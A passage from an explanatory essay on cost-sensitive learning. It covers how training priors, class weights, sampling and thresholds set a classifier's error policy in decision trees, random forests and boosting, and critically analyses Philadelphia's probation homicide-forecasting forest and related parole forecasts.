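With the Gini index, the better question is A on the original data and B on the reduced data. With DKM, B is better on both. Dividing the negatives by five divides *ab* by five in every branch, so every DKM total shrinks by a factor of √5 and the ranking cannot change. The Gini formula also divides by the size of the branch, which shrinks by a different factor in each one, so its ranking can change.

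Elkan's Theorem 3 generalizes this to impurity functions that raise the product of the two class shares to some power. If the power is one half, which gives DKM, the best split is the same at every base rate. For other powers, including one, which gives the Gini index, the best split generally changes with the base rate.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Asymmetric Impurity Functions, Class Weighting, and Optimal Splits for Binary Classification Trees*, proves that weighting a class is equivalent to applying a particular transformation to the impurity function. When Zimmermann gave the positives in a small dataset five times their weight, the best Gini split put more cases on the positive side and left the negative side very pure. Halving their weight produced a smaller and purer positive side. Both changes match what a policy should do, since a tree should be most certain about the cases it labels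 negative when missing a positive is a serious error.

It is less clear how far the splits move in practice. Drummond and Holte first tested four criteria for choosing splits on an artificial problem with one feature, whose values followed two bell curves one standard deviation apart. They varied the class ratio from about 10:1 to 1:10. The split chosen by accuracy moved to the best place each time. The Gini split moved much less, the split chosen by entropy (another standard impurity measure) hardly moved, and the DKM split did not move at all.

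They then ran a modified version of C4.5, a widely used tree program, on six real datasets with twelve cost ratios from 1:60 to 60:1, and recorded which question came first in each tree. With DKM, the first question was nearly always the same. With entropy, whether it changed depended on the dataset, and with the Gini index it changed for many of the ratios. Elkan concluded from theory and from these experiments that changing the class proportions usually has little effect on how a tree is grown. That seems fair for entropy, but it understates the effect with the Gini index.

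A decision tree whose splits respond to costs is not necessarily better. When trees were pruned and labelled according to costs, DKM was the best splitting criterion on three of the six datasets and about equal to the others on two. It had clearly higher costs than the alternatives on only one.

Class proportions often have their largest effect during pruning, which removes branches that do not seem to reduce errors enough to be worth keeping. Elkan points out that when positives are very rare, C4.5 often prunes the whole tree to a single leaf that labels everyone negative. On a diabetes dataset, Drummond and Holte found that the mix of errors made by unpruned DKM trees changed little across a wide range of cost ratios, while the mix made by pruned trees varied much more. Pruning often had a much weaker effect on the other datasets, where C4.5 grew smaller trees and had less to prune.

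Changing a leaf's label can also change how much of the tree is pruned. Therneau and Atkinson (2019), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, describe a tree that predicts which of 81 children will have a spinal deformity after surgery. One side of the tree has a single leaf labelled "present", containing four children with the deformity and three without. If a false alarm counts as more than 4/3 as bad as a miss, the label changes to "absent". Every leaf on that side then has the same label, so the program prunes the whole side away. Therneau and Atkinson say that changing the losses most often alters the amount of pruning rather than the choice of questions.

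### Priors and losses in rpart

The rpart program lets a user enter a policy either as a prior or as a loss matrix, which is a table of error costs. When the user enters a loss matrix, rpart computes altered priors from it to choose the questions that split the data, but labels and prunes the tree using the original priors and the losses. When the user enters a prior, rpart uses it throughout, including for the probabilities it reports at each leaf. With two classes, a correctly converted prior gives the two kinds of error the same relative weight as the loss matrix does, so the trees should be the same even though the reported probabilities differ.

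In practice people often get different trees because the conversion is easy to get wrong. Strobl (2004), in *rpart for CART with weights/priors*, asked other R users why a loss matrix with costs of two to one and a prior of 1/3 and 2/3 gave similar but not identical trees for the spinal data. In that data, 17 children have a deformity and 64 do not, so a prior of 2/3 on the deformity raises its odds from 17/64 to 2, a factor of about 7.5. To match costs of two to one, that prior should have been 34/98, or about 35 percent. Strobl also gave each child with the deformity a weight of two, which reproduced the tree from the loss matrix, with slightly different probabilities.

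Therneau and Atkinson fitted the same data with a prior of 35 percent, which counts a missed deformity about twice as heavily as a false alarm. The tree's first question then split the children into groups of 46 and 35, instead of 62 and 19. Their separate example with a loss matrix kept the original first question, but it weighted false alarms more heavily than misses, by four to three. The two trees were fitted with opposite policies, so they can't show whether the two settings have the same effect.

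Arendacká (2006) used *rpart* on data with 64 children in one class and 17 in the other. Setting losses of 17 and 64, respectively, should be equivalent to setting a prior of one half on each class, because 64 × 17 equals 17 × 64. The results were identical, but when Arendacká asked for the loss on each misclassified child, the program returned the two costs swapped.

rpart itself also had a bug at the time. Until October 2012, it computed altered priors from a transposed loss matrix, according to its change log on R-universe, a site for R packages. With two classes, it therefore chose questions for the reverse of the policy the user had entered, though it still evaluated the chosen questions correctly. In the developers' test case, the correction left the early splits unchanged even though the losses were very unequal, since "a good split still looks good". This is some further evidence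 that labels and pruning often matter more than questions, but it also shows that a reversed policy can go unnoticed for years.

### Random forests

A random forest is a collection of trees, often several hundred, that vote on each case. An engineer can set its policy through the sample that each tree learns from. For a cost ratio of five, the steps are:

1. Draw 100 cases at random from the 100 positives and 180 from the 900 negatives, putting each case back before drawing the next. Some cases will appear more than once and others not at all.
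2. Grow a tree on these 280 cases, considering only a few randomly chosen features at each step. Usually there is no pruning.
3. Repeat this with new draws until there are, say, 500 trees.
4. Run each new person through all the trees, and flag the person if more than half of them vote positive.

A bootstrap sample is drawn with replacement, and it is stratified if the number drawn from each class is fixed. Philadelphia's probation department used stratified bootstrap samples to set its policy.

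In a group of look-alikes with a real probability of 20 percent, about 56 percent of the cases in an average tree's sample are positive. A fully grown tree has very small leaves, so its vote on a new member of the group depends on one or a few sampled cases that happen to be nearby. Roughly 56 percent of the trees will therefore vote positive, and the forest flags the person. For someone at 15 percent, about 47 percent of the trees vote positive, so the forest does not flag them. This is only an approximation, since trees also differ in their splits, but it explains how trees with pure leaves can implement a policy through the chance that a positive case lies nearby. Weighting the cases instead would not change the label of any pure leaf.

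The forest also avoids the main drawback of deletion. Each tree uses only about 18 percent of the negatives, but different trees use different samples, so each negative appears in about 90 of the 500 trees.

The alternative is to draw samples at the natural proportions and flag anyone who gets more than a sixth of the votes. This works if the share of votes is close to the real probability. Mease and colleagues compared methods' probability estimates by the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. On the German loan data, an ordinary random forest scored 0.16, ordinary boosting 0.24, and boosting combined with undersampling 0.18. The vote shares were therefore usable on that dataset, although an average over all cases doesn't show how accurate they were near the one-sixth cutoff.

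### Boosting

Boosting also combines many trees, but grows them one after another. AdaBoost, its best-known version, starts with equal weights on all cases. After each tree, it raises the weights of the cases that the tree misclassified and lowers the others, so that the mistakes count more when it grows the next tree. The final classifier adds up the trees' votes, with more weight on the more accurate trees, and flags a case if the total is above zero.

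Moving the threshold works badly with AdaBoost. Mease and colleagues ran it for 800 rounds on artificial data with known probabilities. By a standard formula for converting scores to probabilities, cases with a true probability between 70 and 80 percent should score between 0.42 and 0.69. Their median score was above 6, which converts to more than 99.999 percent. Scores keep growing with each round, so they reflect the length of training more than the probability. AdaBoost still classified cases well as above or below 50 percent probability, because this depends only on the sign of the score.

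Changing the class proportions uses that strength by making 50 percent in the altered data correspond to the intended threshold. But doing this by copying cases works only early in training. In one experiment, Mease and colleagues generated 1,000 points in a square, with the probability of a positive falling from one near the centre to zero further out. They wanted the boundary at 90 percent, a policy that counts a false positive as nine times as bad as a miss, so they included each negative nine times. The boundary was about right after 50 rounds, but by 1,000 rounds it had moved outwards, towards the 50 percent line.

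AdaBoost always changes the weights of identical copies together. Nine copies of a case therefore behave like one case that starts with nine times the weight, and the influence of the starting weights fades over the rounds. Mease and colleagues solved this by adding a little random noise to the features of eight of the nine copies. With this change, the boundary was still near 90 percent after 5,000 rounds. Undersampling avoids the problem because it creates no copies, but it makes the dataset smaller.

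### Comparing copying, deleting, weighting and thresholds

Zhao compared weighting with threshold moving for six learners on 13 public datasets. Zhao trained each learner at cost ratios of 1:5, 1:1 and 5:1, then drew each classifier's ROC curve by moving its threshold through the whole range. If threshold moving can do everything weighting can, a learner's three curves will coincide. The curves coincided almost exactly for naive Bayes and differed slightly for logistic regression and small neural networks. They differed a great deal for decision trees and two related methods that produce rules and tables, and each curve was best in some part of the range. Zhao concluded that threshold moving is adequate for the first three learners, but that the others need the costs during training.

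This doesn't refute Elkan's view that class proportions have little effect on trees, because Elkan was recommending unpruned trees, which Zhao did not test. Zhao used the version of C4.5 in Weka, a machine-learning toolkit, with its default settings, which include pruning. The trees that Zhao prints to show how much their structure changes come from the Pima diabetes data, where Drummond and Holte had found that pruning had a large effect. A pruned tree also has few leaves and therefore few distinct probabilities, so its threshold can move only in large jumps. Zhao plots curves but doesn't give the total cost at each policy, so the results don't show how much money the weighting would save or how much harm it would prevent.

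*Learning When Data Sets are Imbalanced and When Costs are Unequal* (Maloof, 2003) found closer agreement in one application, detecting rooftops in aerial images. The data contained 781 rooftops and 17,048 other shapes. Maloof trained on 60 percent of the cases and tested on the rest, using ten levels of undersampling and ten of oversampling, and repeated this ten times. For naive Bayes, both kinds of sampling produced almost the same ROC curve as moving the threshold. For C5.0, the commercial successor to C4.5, the curves were similar but further apart.

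The methods differed in how much of the curve they could reach. With naive Bayes, undersampling produced classifiers that found between 59 and 97 percent of the rooftops. Oversampling, with ten to about a hundred copies of each rooftop, covered only the range from 74 to 85 percent. Maloof calculated that raising the training prior to 90 percent would take 196 copies of each rooftop, more than 153,000 cases in all. Undersampling could achieve the same prior by keeping about 87 of the other shapes, which might be too few to learn from. A threshold can be set anywhere without adding or discarding training cases.

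Maloof also gives an example in which an apparent gap between two methods was a difference in policy. The task was to predict which released prisoners would reoffend, and 27.5 percent of those in the training data had. At its default threshold, naive Bayes identified only 36 percent of the reoffenders. An older statistical model identified 72 percent, but it also wrongly flagged many more of the prisoners who did not reoffend. When Maloof changed only the threshold, naive Bayes matched the older model on both kinds of error, though neither method was much better than chance.

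In *C4.5, Class Imbalance, and Cost Sensitivity* (2003), Drummond and Holte found that deleting examples of one class (undersampling) and copying examples of the other (oversampling) can have very different effects even when they produce the same class proportions. They ran C4.5 on altered versions of several public datasets and measured the expected cost across the full range of policies. The trees adapted reasonably well to undersampling but often barely changed with oversampling. On a dataset of 208 sonar readings, the trees grown from heavily oversampled data made nearly the same errors as the tree grown from the original data.

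Oversampling does so little partly because it reduces pruning, although Drummond and Holte did not find pruning to be the main cause of the difference between oversampling and undersampling. C4.5 removes branches that rest on too few cases. Copies make a branch look better supported than it is, so C4.5 prunes less and the tree keeps small leaves that fit individual cases. Those leaves contain mostly one class, and more copies of that class don't change their labels. Deleting cases has the opposite effect, because many branches never grow. When Drummond and Holte switched off pruning and allowed leaves with a single case, oversampling had almost no effect on the costs. Undersampling still affected them, so the gap between the two methods remained.

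Raising the pruning and stopping settings in proportion to the number of copies made oversampling respond to costs. Even then, it at best matched undersampling, and it took longer to run. Class weights inside C4.5 followed the same pattern. Raising the weight of one class gave results close to those of copying its cases, while lowering the weight of the other class did as well as deleting cases, or sometimes better. In theory, the two changes are equivalent because only the ratio of the weights matters, but they differ in C4.5 because some of its settings are absolute numbers of cases.

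They also compared every tree with the better of two trivial rules, flagging everyone or flagging no one, judged by misclassification cost. On a credit dataset, even the undersampled trees were only marginally better than this rule once the combined imbalance of classes and costs exceeded nine to one. An engineer with an extreme policy should make this comparison before choosing a form of sampling.

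Batista (2004) found the opposite in tests of ten methods on 13 datasets, where oversampling generally gave better results than undersampling. The studies may disagree because they used different measures. Batista used the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases over all thresholds, and deleting cases makes ranking harder. Drummond and Holte measured whether a tree trained for a given policy had low costs under that policy. Their measure matters more to someone with a fixed cost ratio, although their result comes from one tree program with particular pruning rules.

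### Reasons to change the data, and reasons not to

The case for prior shifting is strongest when the number of training cases is limited. Weiss and Provost describe a dataset for telling business telephone lines from residential ones. The researchers had to summarize about 600 million call records to produce 650,000 training cases, and could not process all the available data. Someone who has to leave out most of the data anyway can choose how many cases of each class to keep. In Weiss and Provost's experiments on 26 datasets, with the number of training cases held fixed, the natural proportions generally gave low error rates, while balanced classes gave good rankings. They had corrected the leaf labels of their trees for the altered proportions, so these results show how well the trees learned, not how the proportions affect policy. The results suggest that when the number of training cases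 is fixed, choosing a training prior for policy reasons need not make the classifier worse, at least when the prior is near balance.

Some programs accept neither weights nor costs and return only labels, so an engineer can set their policy only through the training data. The need to change the data is weaker with boosting, which returns scores, though these are poor estimates of probability. Prior shifting can also help a model that is too simple for its data, as in the logistic regression example, by making it fit best near the threshold. How much this helps depends on how the model misfits the data, which an engineer seldom knows in advance. Zhao's nearly identical curves for logistic regression suggest that the gain is often small at cost ratios of up to five.

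Deleting cases throws away information, and more of it as the policy becomes more extreme. A cost ratio of 100 would leave only nine of the 900 negatives. A forest can recover most of the loss by drawing new samples for each tree, but a single tree or regression can't. Copying cases keeps all the information, but it slows training and can lead the learner to fit the copied cases too closely. If a program accepts weights or costs, there is little reason to delete or copy cases. In a guide to the data-mining program Rattle, Togaware mentions that users can raise the prior of an important class, but suggests that using the loss matrix might be better.

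Prior shifting also requires retraining the classifier for each cost ratio. Zhao points out that this matters most when decision-makers can't state their costs precisely and want to look at a range of policies. To compare 20 cost ratios, they need only one classifier with threshold moving but 20 classifiers with prior shifting. For trees, Drummond and Holte suggested an intermediate option in 2000. An organization could grow one tree with the DKM criterion and send it to all its sites, where local staff would prune it to suit their own costs and base rates. The top splits would be the same at every site, which would also make the tree easier for experts to check.

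Elkan, whose theorem gives the formula for changing the number of negatives, advises against using it with naive Bayes or decision trees. He recommends training on the data as given, estimating probabilities, and applying the threshold that the costs imply. For trees, this means not pruning, and smoothing the estimates from small leaves. One common method adds one imaginary case of each class to every leaf, so a leaf with a single positive gets a probability of 2/3 instead of 1. This can cause errors when the threshold is low, because the imaginary cases pull each estimate towards one half even when the base rate is only 10 percent. A leaf with three negatives and no positives gets a probability of 1/5, so a tree with a cost ratio of five, and therefore a threshold of 1/6, would flag everyone in it. To allow for such errors, Elkan suggests also adjusting the threshold empirically if necessary,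 which requires a set of real cases, at their natural proportions, that the learner has not seen.

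## Did a ten-to-one policy come out as ten to one in Philadelphia?

Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department had about 50,000 people under supervision in the 2000s. In 2006 they made up over 22 percent of the people arrested for murder in the city and 16 percent of its murder victims. An officer typically supervised 150 to 200 people and saw most of them once a month, whatever risk they posed. In 2005 the department asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which clients would commit murder, so that it could concentrate its resources on them. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes the random forest that resulted.

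### How the ratio went in

The researchers used more than 66,000 cases that began between January 2002 and June 2004, and followed each one for two years. A case was positive if prosecutors charged the person with homicide or attempted homicide in that time. Attempts counted because whether a victim dies often depends on where a bullet lands and how quickly an ambulance arrives. The researchers picked 30,000 cases at random for training and kept the rest for testing. Only 322 of the training cases were positive, a base rate of 1.1 percent.

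Berk and colleagues first fitted a logistic regression with the usual threshold of one half. With so few positives, it flagged only two of 30,000 people, one of them a false positive.

The researchers therefore talked with officials several times about how serious each kind of error was. The officials thought it was very serious to miss a future murderer. A false positive did not trouble them much, because it mainly meant extra services for one more person, and those might do some good anyway. Someone the forest wrongly flagged for murder was also likely to commit other serious crimes. When the researchers pressed for a number, the officials generally agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a false positive.

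Berk and colleagues built this ratio into the forest by fixing how many positives and negatives each tree was trained on, citing the altered priors of the 1984 book in support. They chose the sample sizes by trial and error rather than calculating them from the ratio, adjusting them until the forest made roughly ten false positives for every false negative. The version they settled on made 1,764 false positives and 185 false negatives, a ratio of 9.5. (These counts come from out-of-bag forecasts, in which each case is classified using only the trees that were not trained on it.) They did not report the sample sizes. Elkan's formula would have given 2,968 negatives for the 322 positives, or about nine to one.

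The finished forest gave these results on the test cases:

| | Charged within two years | Not charged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 | 2,340 |
| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 | 30,850 |
| Total | 345 | 32,845 | 33,190 |

The error ratio here is 11.1, so the policy came out close to its target by the researchers' own measure. The forest flagged 43 percent of the people whom prosecutors later charged. Berk and colleagues also report that a little under eight in 100 of the flagged people faced a charge, an eightfold improvement on the base rate. They seem to have divided the true positives by the false positives instead of by everyone flagged. The correct share is 7.2 percent in training and 6.3 percent in the test, about six times the base rate, which is still a considerable achievement for such a rare crime.

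### An error ratio is not a cost ratio

In *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, a letter to the journal that had published the study, Seed (2009) objected to how Berk and colleagues had checked their policy. They had assumed they were applying a cost ratio of ten because they had about ten times as many false positives as false negatives. Seed replied that a cost ratio should be used to decide each person's case separately. With a ratio of ten, the probability threshold is 9.1 percent, and the number of errors of each kind then depends on who is in the population.

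The same cost ratio can produce very different error ratios, depending on how risk is distributed. Two hypothetical towns each have 10,000 people on probation, and everyone's exact risk of committing a serious crime is known. In the first town, 1,000 people have a 20 percent risk and the other 9,000 have a 1 percent risk. A policy with a cost ratio of ten flags only the 1,000, producing 800 false positives and 90 false negatives, an error ratio of 8.9. In the second town, only 100 people have a 20 percent risk and the rest have a 1 percent risk. The same policy produces 80 false positives and 99 false negatives, an error ratio of 0.8.

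Suppose officials in the second town believe that a ten-to-one policy should produce ten false positives for each miss. To reach that ratio, they must flag about 835 more people, each with a 1 percent chance of offending. This finds about eight more offenders and adds about 827 false positives. If a false positive costs one unit and a miss costs ten, the total cost rises from 1,070 units to about 1,813, which is more than the 1,190 units it would cost to flag nobody.

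Philadelphia's forest similarly did worse on the test cases than flagging nobody would have. At ten to one, its 2,193 false positives and 198 false negatives cost 2,193 + 10 × 198 = 4,173 units. Flagging nobody would have missed all 345 positives, at a cost of 3,450. Seed's letter contains some small errors, such as counting 348 positives, but correcting them doesn't change the conclusion.

The forest does badly on this measure because too few of the people it flagged were positive. Only 6.3 percent were, give or take about one percentage point for chance, and a ten-to-one policy requires at least 9.1 percent. The forest made 14.9 false positives for each true positive, so it beats flagging nobody only if the cost ratio is above about 15. It beats flagging everybody up to a ratio of about 155. The forest is therefore better than both of these trivial rules over a wide range of cost ratios,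 but that range doesn't include ten to one.

Tuning the error ratio to match the cost ratio goes wrong unless the classifier finds more than half of the positives. Flagging cases is better than flagging none if there are fewer false positives than the cost ratio times the true positives. The tuning makes the false positives equal to the cost ratio times the false negatives, so the true positives must outnumber the false negatives. The Philadelphia forest found 43 percent of the positives. Most classifiers will probably also find less than half when the events are rare and hard to predict.

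Seed went further and wrote that, by their own rules, the researchers should have treated every subject as negative. That doesn't follow, because 6.3 percent is an average. Some of the 2,340 people probably had risks well above 9.1 percent, and a forest with a smaller share of positives in its samples might have flagged mainly those people. The researchers could have found suitable sample sizes by the same trial and error, aiming for the lowest total misclassification cost on the out-of-bag cases instead of a particular error ratio.

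Seed also thought the study unfair to logistic regression, since Berk and colleagues had built the costs into the forest but left the regression's threshold at one half. At ten to one, even that regression had a total misclassification cost of only 3,211 units on the training cases, against 3,614 for the forest. This is weak evidence for the regression, because it flagged only two people in 30,000, which is practically the same as flagging nobody. Seed wanted the forest compared with a carefully fitted regression that flags everyone whose predicted risk is above 9.1 percent. That would have shown whether the forest's advantage came from handling the data better or only from its lower effective threshold.

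### Was ten the right number?

The forest may still have been worth using if the officials' ratio was too low, as their own description of the errors suggests. Seed treated a false positive as holding someone in prison unnecessarily. But the department wanted the forecasts for allocating supervision and services, and its officials thought an unneeded place might still help the person. If so, a missed murder could easily be more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. Seed agreed that the ratio might be too low. At 100 to one, the forest's weighted errors total about 36 percent less than those from flagging nobody.

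The outcome data may also make the forest look worse than it was. Berk and colleagues believed that fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders led to an arrest, so some of the 2,193 people in the false-positive cell may have killed or tried to kill someone without facing a charge. If 66 of them had, the forest would have done as well as flagging nobody, counting each false negative as ten false positives.

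On the other hand, a miss is costly only to the extent that a flag would have prevented the crime. Suppose the officials were thinking of the full harm of a murder, and extra services would prevent one murder in five. Missing a future murderer then costs at most two units more than flagging one, not ten, and the forest looks much worse. Berk and colleagues did not know whether the services would work and hoped to find out through a randomized trial. Some people the forest flagged committed new crimes before the department could do anything meaningful for them.

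Berk and colleagues reassured readers that varying the ratio between 7 and 12 did not change the results enough for anyone involved to object. This is useful, since officials can hardly tell a ratio of 9 from 11. But it shows only what the people involved were willing to accept, and the whole range lies below 15, the ratio at which the forest becomes worth using.

A better argument for the method is that it makes the ratio visible. A probation officer who judges risk by experience also trades one error against the other, but nobody can inspect the rate. Berk and colleagues call a statistical forecast "transparent and debatable", and Seed's letter supports this, because anyone can repeat its calculations from the published tables. Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2010) published an *Authors' response* in the same journal.

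An agreed ratio also suits only the use it was chosen for. Officials had chosen ten to one for assigning extra services, but Philadelphia's judges asked for the homicide forecasts to help them decide on bail. A false positive could then mean jail before trial, which is close to the harm Seed had in mind, so ten to one would no longer be a good guide.

### A ratio set by the number of places

Accounts differ on whether the department ever used the homicide forest. Berk and colleagues wrote in 2009 that it was screening new cases, and that a special unit with caseloads under 20 oversaw the people it flagged. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, say that the department never used the homicide forecasts on incoming cases. They describe three later forests, Models A, B and C. The first went live in March 2009, and by the time of their report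 the three had processed nearly 115,000 new cases.

These models forecast a wider group of serious offences: murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery and sexual crimes. They also distinguished lesser offending from none, but the policy question here concerns only the people they flagged as high risk. The officials again began with a cost ratio of ten. The resulting forest flagged far more people than the department could supervise closely, since it had capacity for only about 15 percent of its caseload. The ratio came down over further attempts, and Model C, the last of the three, made 11,700 false positives and 4,468 false negatives on the cases used to build it. Barnes and Hyatt divide the first number by the second, call the result, 2.6, the final cost ratio, and write that the department deemed a false negative slightly more than two and a half times as costly as a false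 positive.

The constraint was the number of people the department could supervise, and nothing in Barnes and Hyatt's account suggests that officials had come to think a missed violent offender less harmful. In an interview with the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, they said they had to know before building the model that the high-risk group could not go much above 15 or 18 percent. The limit later turned out to be looser than it had seemed, because many people forecast as high risk were already under close supervision, and slightly under half of the high-risk caseload was in jail or prison on any given day. The department then allowed the models to flag more people.

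An agency with a fixed number of places can fill them without a cost ratio by ranking people by risk and starting from the top, provided that the last person it flags is still worth a place. The resulting error ratio depends on the number of places and on how predictable the crimes are. Calling it a cost ratio repeats the confusion that Seed pointed out three years earlier.

Barnes and Hyatt also tested the models on cases from 2001, which none of them had learned from. Their tables make it possible to do Seed's calculation again:

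| | Homicide forest, test cases | Model C, cases used to build it | Model C, 2001 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 2,193 | 11,700 | 1,781 |
| False negatives | 198 | 4,468 | 878 |
| True positives | 147 | 7,112 | 472 |
| Error ratio | 11.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Positives among those flagged | 6.3% | 37.8% | 20.9% |
| Cost ratio needed to beat flagging nobody | 14.9 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

At a cost ratio of 2.6, Model C is well worth using on the cases used to build it, but not on the 2001 cases, where it costs about 4,064 units and flagging nobody costs 3,510. At ten to one, it costs 10,561 units on the 2001 cases, compared with 13,500 for flagging nobody. So on the 2001 cases the model was worth using under the ten-to-one policy that officials had first asked for, but not under the 2.6 ratio that Barnes and Hyatt attribute to them. Models A and B give much the same result, with break-even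 ratios of about 3.5 and 3.7.

Barnes and Hyatt suggest that Model C did worse on the 2001 cases because the two groups of people differed slightly. Another possible reason is that the 119,988 cases used to build it came from only 71,976 people. A tree could be trained on one of a person's cases and tested on another with nearly the same features and, often, the same later crime, which would make the out-of-bag results too favourable. Overall accuracy did not fall in this way for Model B, which had far fewer decision points and so less room to memorize individuals.

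Whether the model passes also depends on the follow-up period used to judge its forecasts. Of the people Model C flagged in the 2001 cases, 21 percent were charged with a new serious offence within two years, 36 percent within five and 45 percent within eight. Over five years the break-even ratio falls to about 1.8, so the model passes with its ratio of 2.6. Whether those later crimes should count depends on whether supervision at the start of a case could have prevented them.

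These details affected practice because the department's leaders told staff to follow the forecasts even when they strongly disagreed. An officer who found a history of sexual offending in a low-risk client's records could have the person moved to moderate supervision, but such exceptions were limited. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* reports that Philadelphia had used the tool for four years, so its account dates from about 2013.

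### From supervision to parole

Berk then applied the method to parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where false positives do more harm. The parole board decides whether to release people from state prison, so a false positive can keep someone locked up who would have committed no crime. Berk discussed the general problem in *Balancing the Costs of Forecasting Errors in Parole Decisions* (2011). The same issue of the law review carried articles on Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That ratio is also ten to one, but it treats false positives as the worse error, the opposite of Philadelphia's policy.

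In *Algorithmic criminology* (2013), Berk presented the freedom to weight the two errors differently as one of the main attractions of machine learning for criminal justice. The parole board's forecasts also came from a random forest, which predicted whether each person would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for another crime, or not arrested. The board began receiving the forecasts between July and December 2012, along with a rating of how consistently the trees had voted.

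Berk (2016), in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions and Recidivism*, compared cases where a forecast was available in time for the hearing with cases where it was not. Among people who had reached their first parole date, the board released 62 percent without a forecast and 58 percent with one. The difference was larger for people serving a sentence for a nonviolent crime when the forest confidently predicted a violent one. The board released 54 percent of them when the forecast arrived too late and 39 percent when it was available.

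Berk also looked at arrests after release. Once most hearings had forecasts, the odds of an arrest fell by about a third for violent crimes and about a fifth for nonviolent crimes. It is hard to say how much of this the forecasts caused. The board introduced them gradually, so there was no single date around which to look for a change, and Berk notes that discussions about the forecasts may have led members to make better use of the information they already had.

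A parole board also weakens the link between the forest's policy and the decisions people receive when it treats a forecast as one piece of evidence among many. In Philadelphia, the class sample sizes largely determined who got close supervision, but in the parole hearings each board member could still apply a different ratio to the same forecast. When Berk built another random forest to imitate the board's decisions, he had no policy reason to prefer one kind of error and gave both the same weight.

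## Can class proportions express a policy over three or more outcomes?

A policy over two outcomes needs only one cost ratio, which a single training prior can express, but a policy over three can contain more ratios than the class proportions can express. Many forecasts distinguish more than two outcomes. Pennsylvania's parole forecasts separated arrests for violent crimes, arrests for other crimes and no arrest, and Philadelphia's later probation models sorted people into high, moderate and low risk.

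### Six kinds of error, two free numbers

Suppose a police force wants to forecast whether each suspect will commit a serious offence (high risk), only lesser offences (moderate risk) or no offence (low risk) over the next two years. An invented policy might set these costs:

| | Forecast high | Forecast moderate | Forecast low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually high | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Actually moderate | 1 | 0 | 2 |
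| Actually low | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Three classes allow six kinds of error. Only their relative costs matter, so officials have to choose five ratios, each comparing the cost of one error with the cost of the sixth. Class proportions provide only two free numbers, because the three shares must add up to 100 percent. With four classes there are 11 ratios and three free shares, and with ten classes there are 89 ratios and nine free shares.

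Two numbers are enough to express a policy over three outcomes if the cost of an error depends only on the person's actual class. Let *L* be the cost of misclassifying a member of a class, whichever wrong class is forecast, and *p* the probability that the person belongs to that class. The expected cost of forecasting a class is the sum of *pL* over the other classes, which is lowest when the forecast class has the largest *pL*. Changing the class proportions multiplies each class's probability by a weight and rescales the results, and an ordinary learner then picks the most probable class. If the weights equal the costs, that is the class with the largest *pL*.

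Therneau and Atkinson note that altered priors can replace a table of losses only if the table has this form. The invented policy's table doesn't, because the loss for forecasting low risk for a high-risk person is five times the loss for forecasting moderate risk.

### Collapsing the table to one cost per class

Tree programs have usually dealt with such tables by adding up each row. With more than two classes, rpart uses the row total as the cost of misclassifying a member of that class. *On Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2006) describes the same sum as the traditional way to weight training cases and traces it to the 1984 book by Breiman and colleagues. The row totals in the invented policy are 12, 3 and 3, so each high-risk case gets four times the weight of any other case.

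This can change decisions, as two suspects with known probabilities show:

| | Suspect A | Suspect B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of high, moderate, low | 25%, 30%, 45% | 40%, 55%, 5% |
| Expected cost of forecasting high | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| Expected cost of forecasting moderate | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Expected cost of forecasting low | 3.10 | 5.10 |
| Cheapest forecast | Moderate | High |
| Forecast with weights of 4, 1 and 1 | High | High |

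The weights give the wrong forecast for suspect A. The row total for the high-risk class includes the cost of 10 for a low-risk forecast, which is irrelevant to the choice between high and moderate.

No set of class weights, and so no training prior, gets both suspects right. Classifying suspect A correctly requires the weight on the high-risk class to be less than 1.2 times the weight on the moderate class, while classifying suspect B correctly requires it to be more than 1.375 times that weight.

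Under the invented policy, forecasting high instead of moderate lowers the misclassification cost by two units if the person is actually high risk and raises it by one unit if not. High is therefore the better forecast of the two whenever the probability that the person is high risk is above one third, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between moderate and low. But a learner trained on altered class proportions compares the weighted probability of high with the weighted probability of moderate, so the split affects its forecast.

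In rpart, the row totals affect only the choice of questions, not the labels, so the damage is limited. A random forest that gets its policy from the mix of classes in its samples lacks this protection because it assigns labels by counting votes. An engineer who wants the full policy can instead estimate the three probabilities and calculate the expected cost of each forecast, as in the table above. This requires reliable probabilities and a figure for each of the six costs.

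### Zhou and Liu's consistency condition

Zhou and Liu proposed checking the costs before changing any class proportions. For each pair of classes, they want the ratio of the two weights to equal the ratio of the two costs of confusing those classes:

weight of class *i* / weight of class *j* = (cost of calling an *i* a *j*) / (cost of calling a *j* an *i*)

They call the costs consistent if one set of weights satisfies this for every pair. To test for consistency, they write one linear equation per pair, with one unknown weight per class. A suitable set of weights exists only if the rank of the system's matrix is smaller than the number of classes. For three classes, the ratio for high and moderate multiplied by the ratio for moderate and low must equal the ratio for high and low.

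The invented policy fails the test. Its first two ratios are both 2, so the third would have to be 4, but it is 10/2, or 5. If forecasting low for a high-risk person cost 8 instead of 10, the third ratio would be 4 and the costs would be consistent, with weights of 4, 2 and 1.

Even then, the weights don't guarantee the decision with the lowest expected cost. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, suspect A's scores are 1.00 for high, 0.60 for moderate and 0.45 for low, so the forecast is still high. But a moderate forecast still has the lowest expected cost, at 0.95 against 1.20. The condition ensures a correct choice between two classes only for people with no chance of belonging to the third.

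The loss can be much larger. Suppose confusing neighbouring classes costs 1 in either direction, and confusing the two extremes costs 10 in either direction. These costs are consistent, and the weights should be equal. If someone has a 42 percent chance of being high risk, 20 percent of being moderate and 38 percent of being low, equal weights lead to a forecast of high, with an expected cost of 4.0. A forecast of moderate would have an expected cost of only 0.8, because it is never wrong by more than one step. Picking the most probable class, with or without weights, doesn't account for how far wrong a forecast might be.

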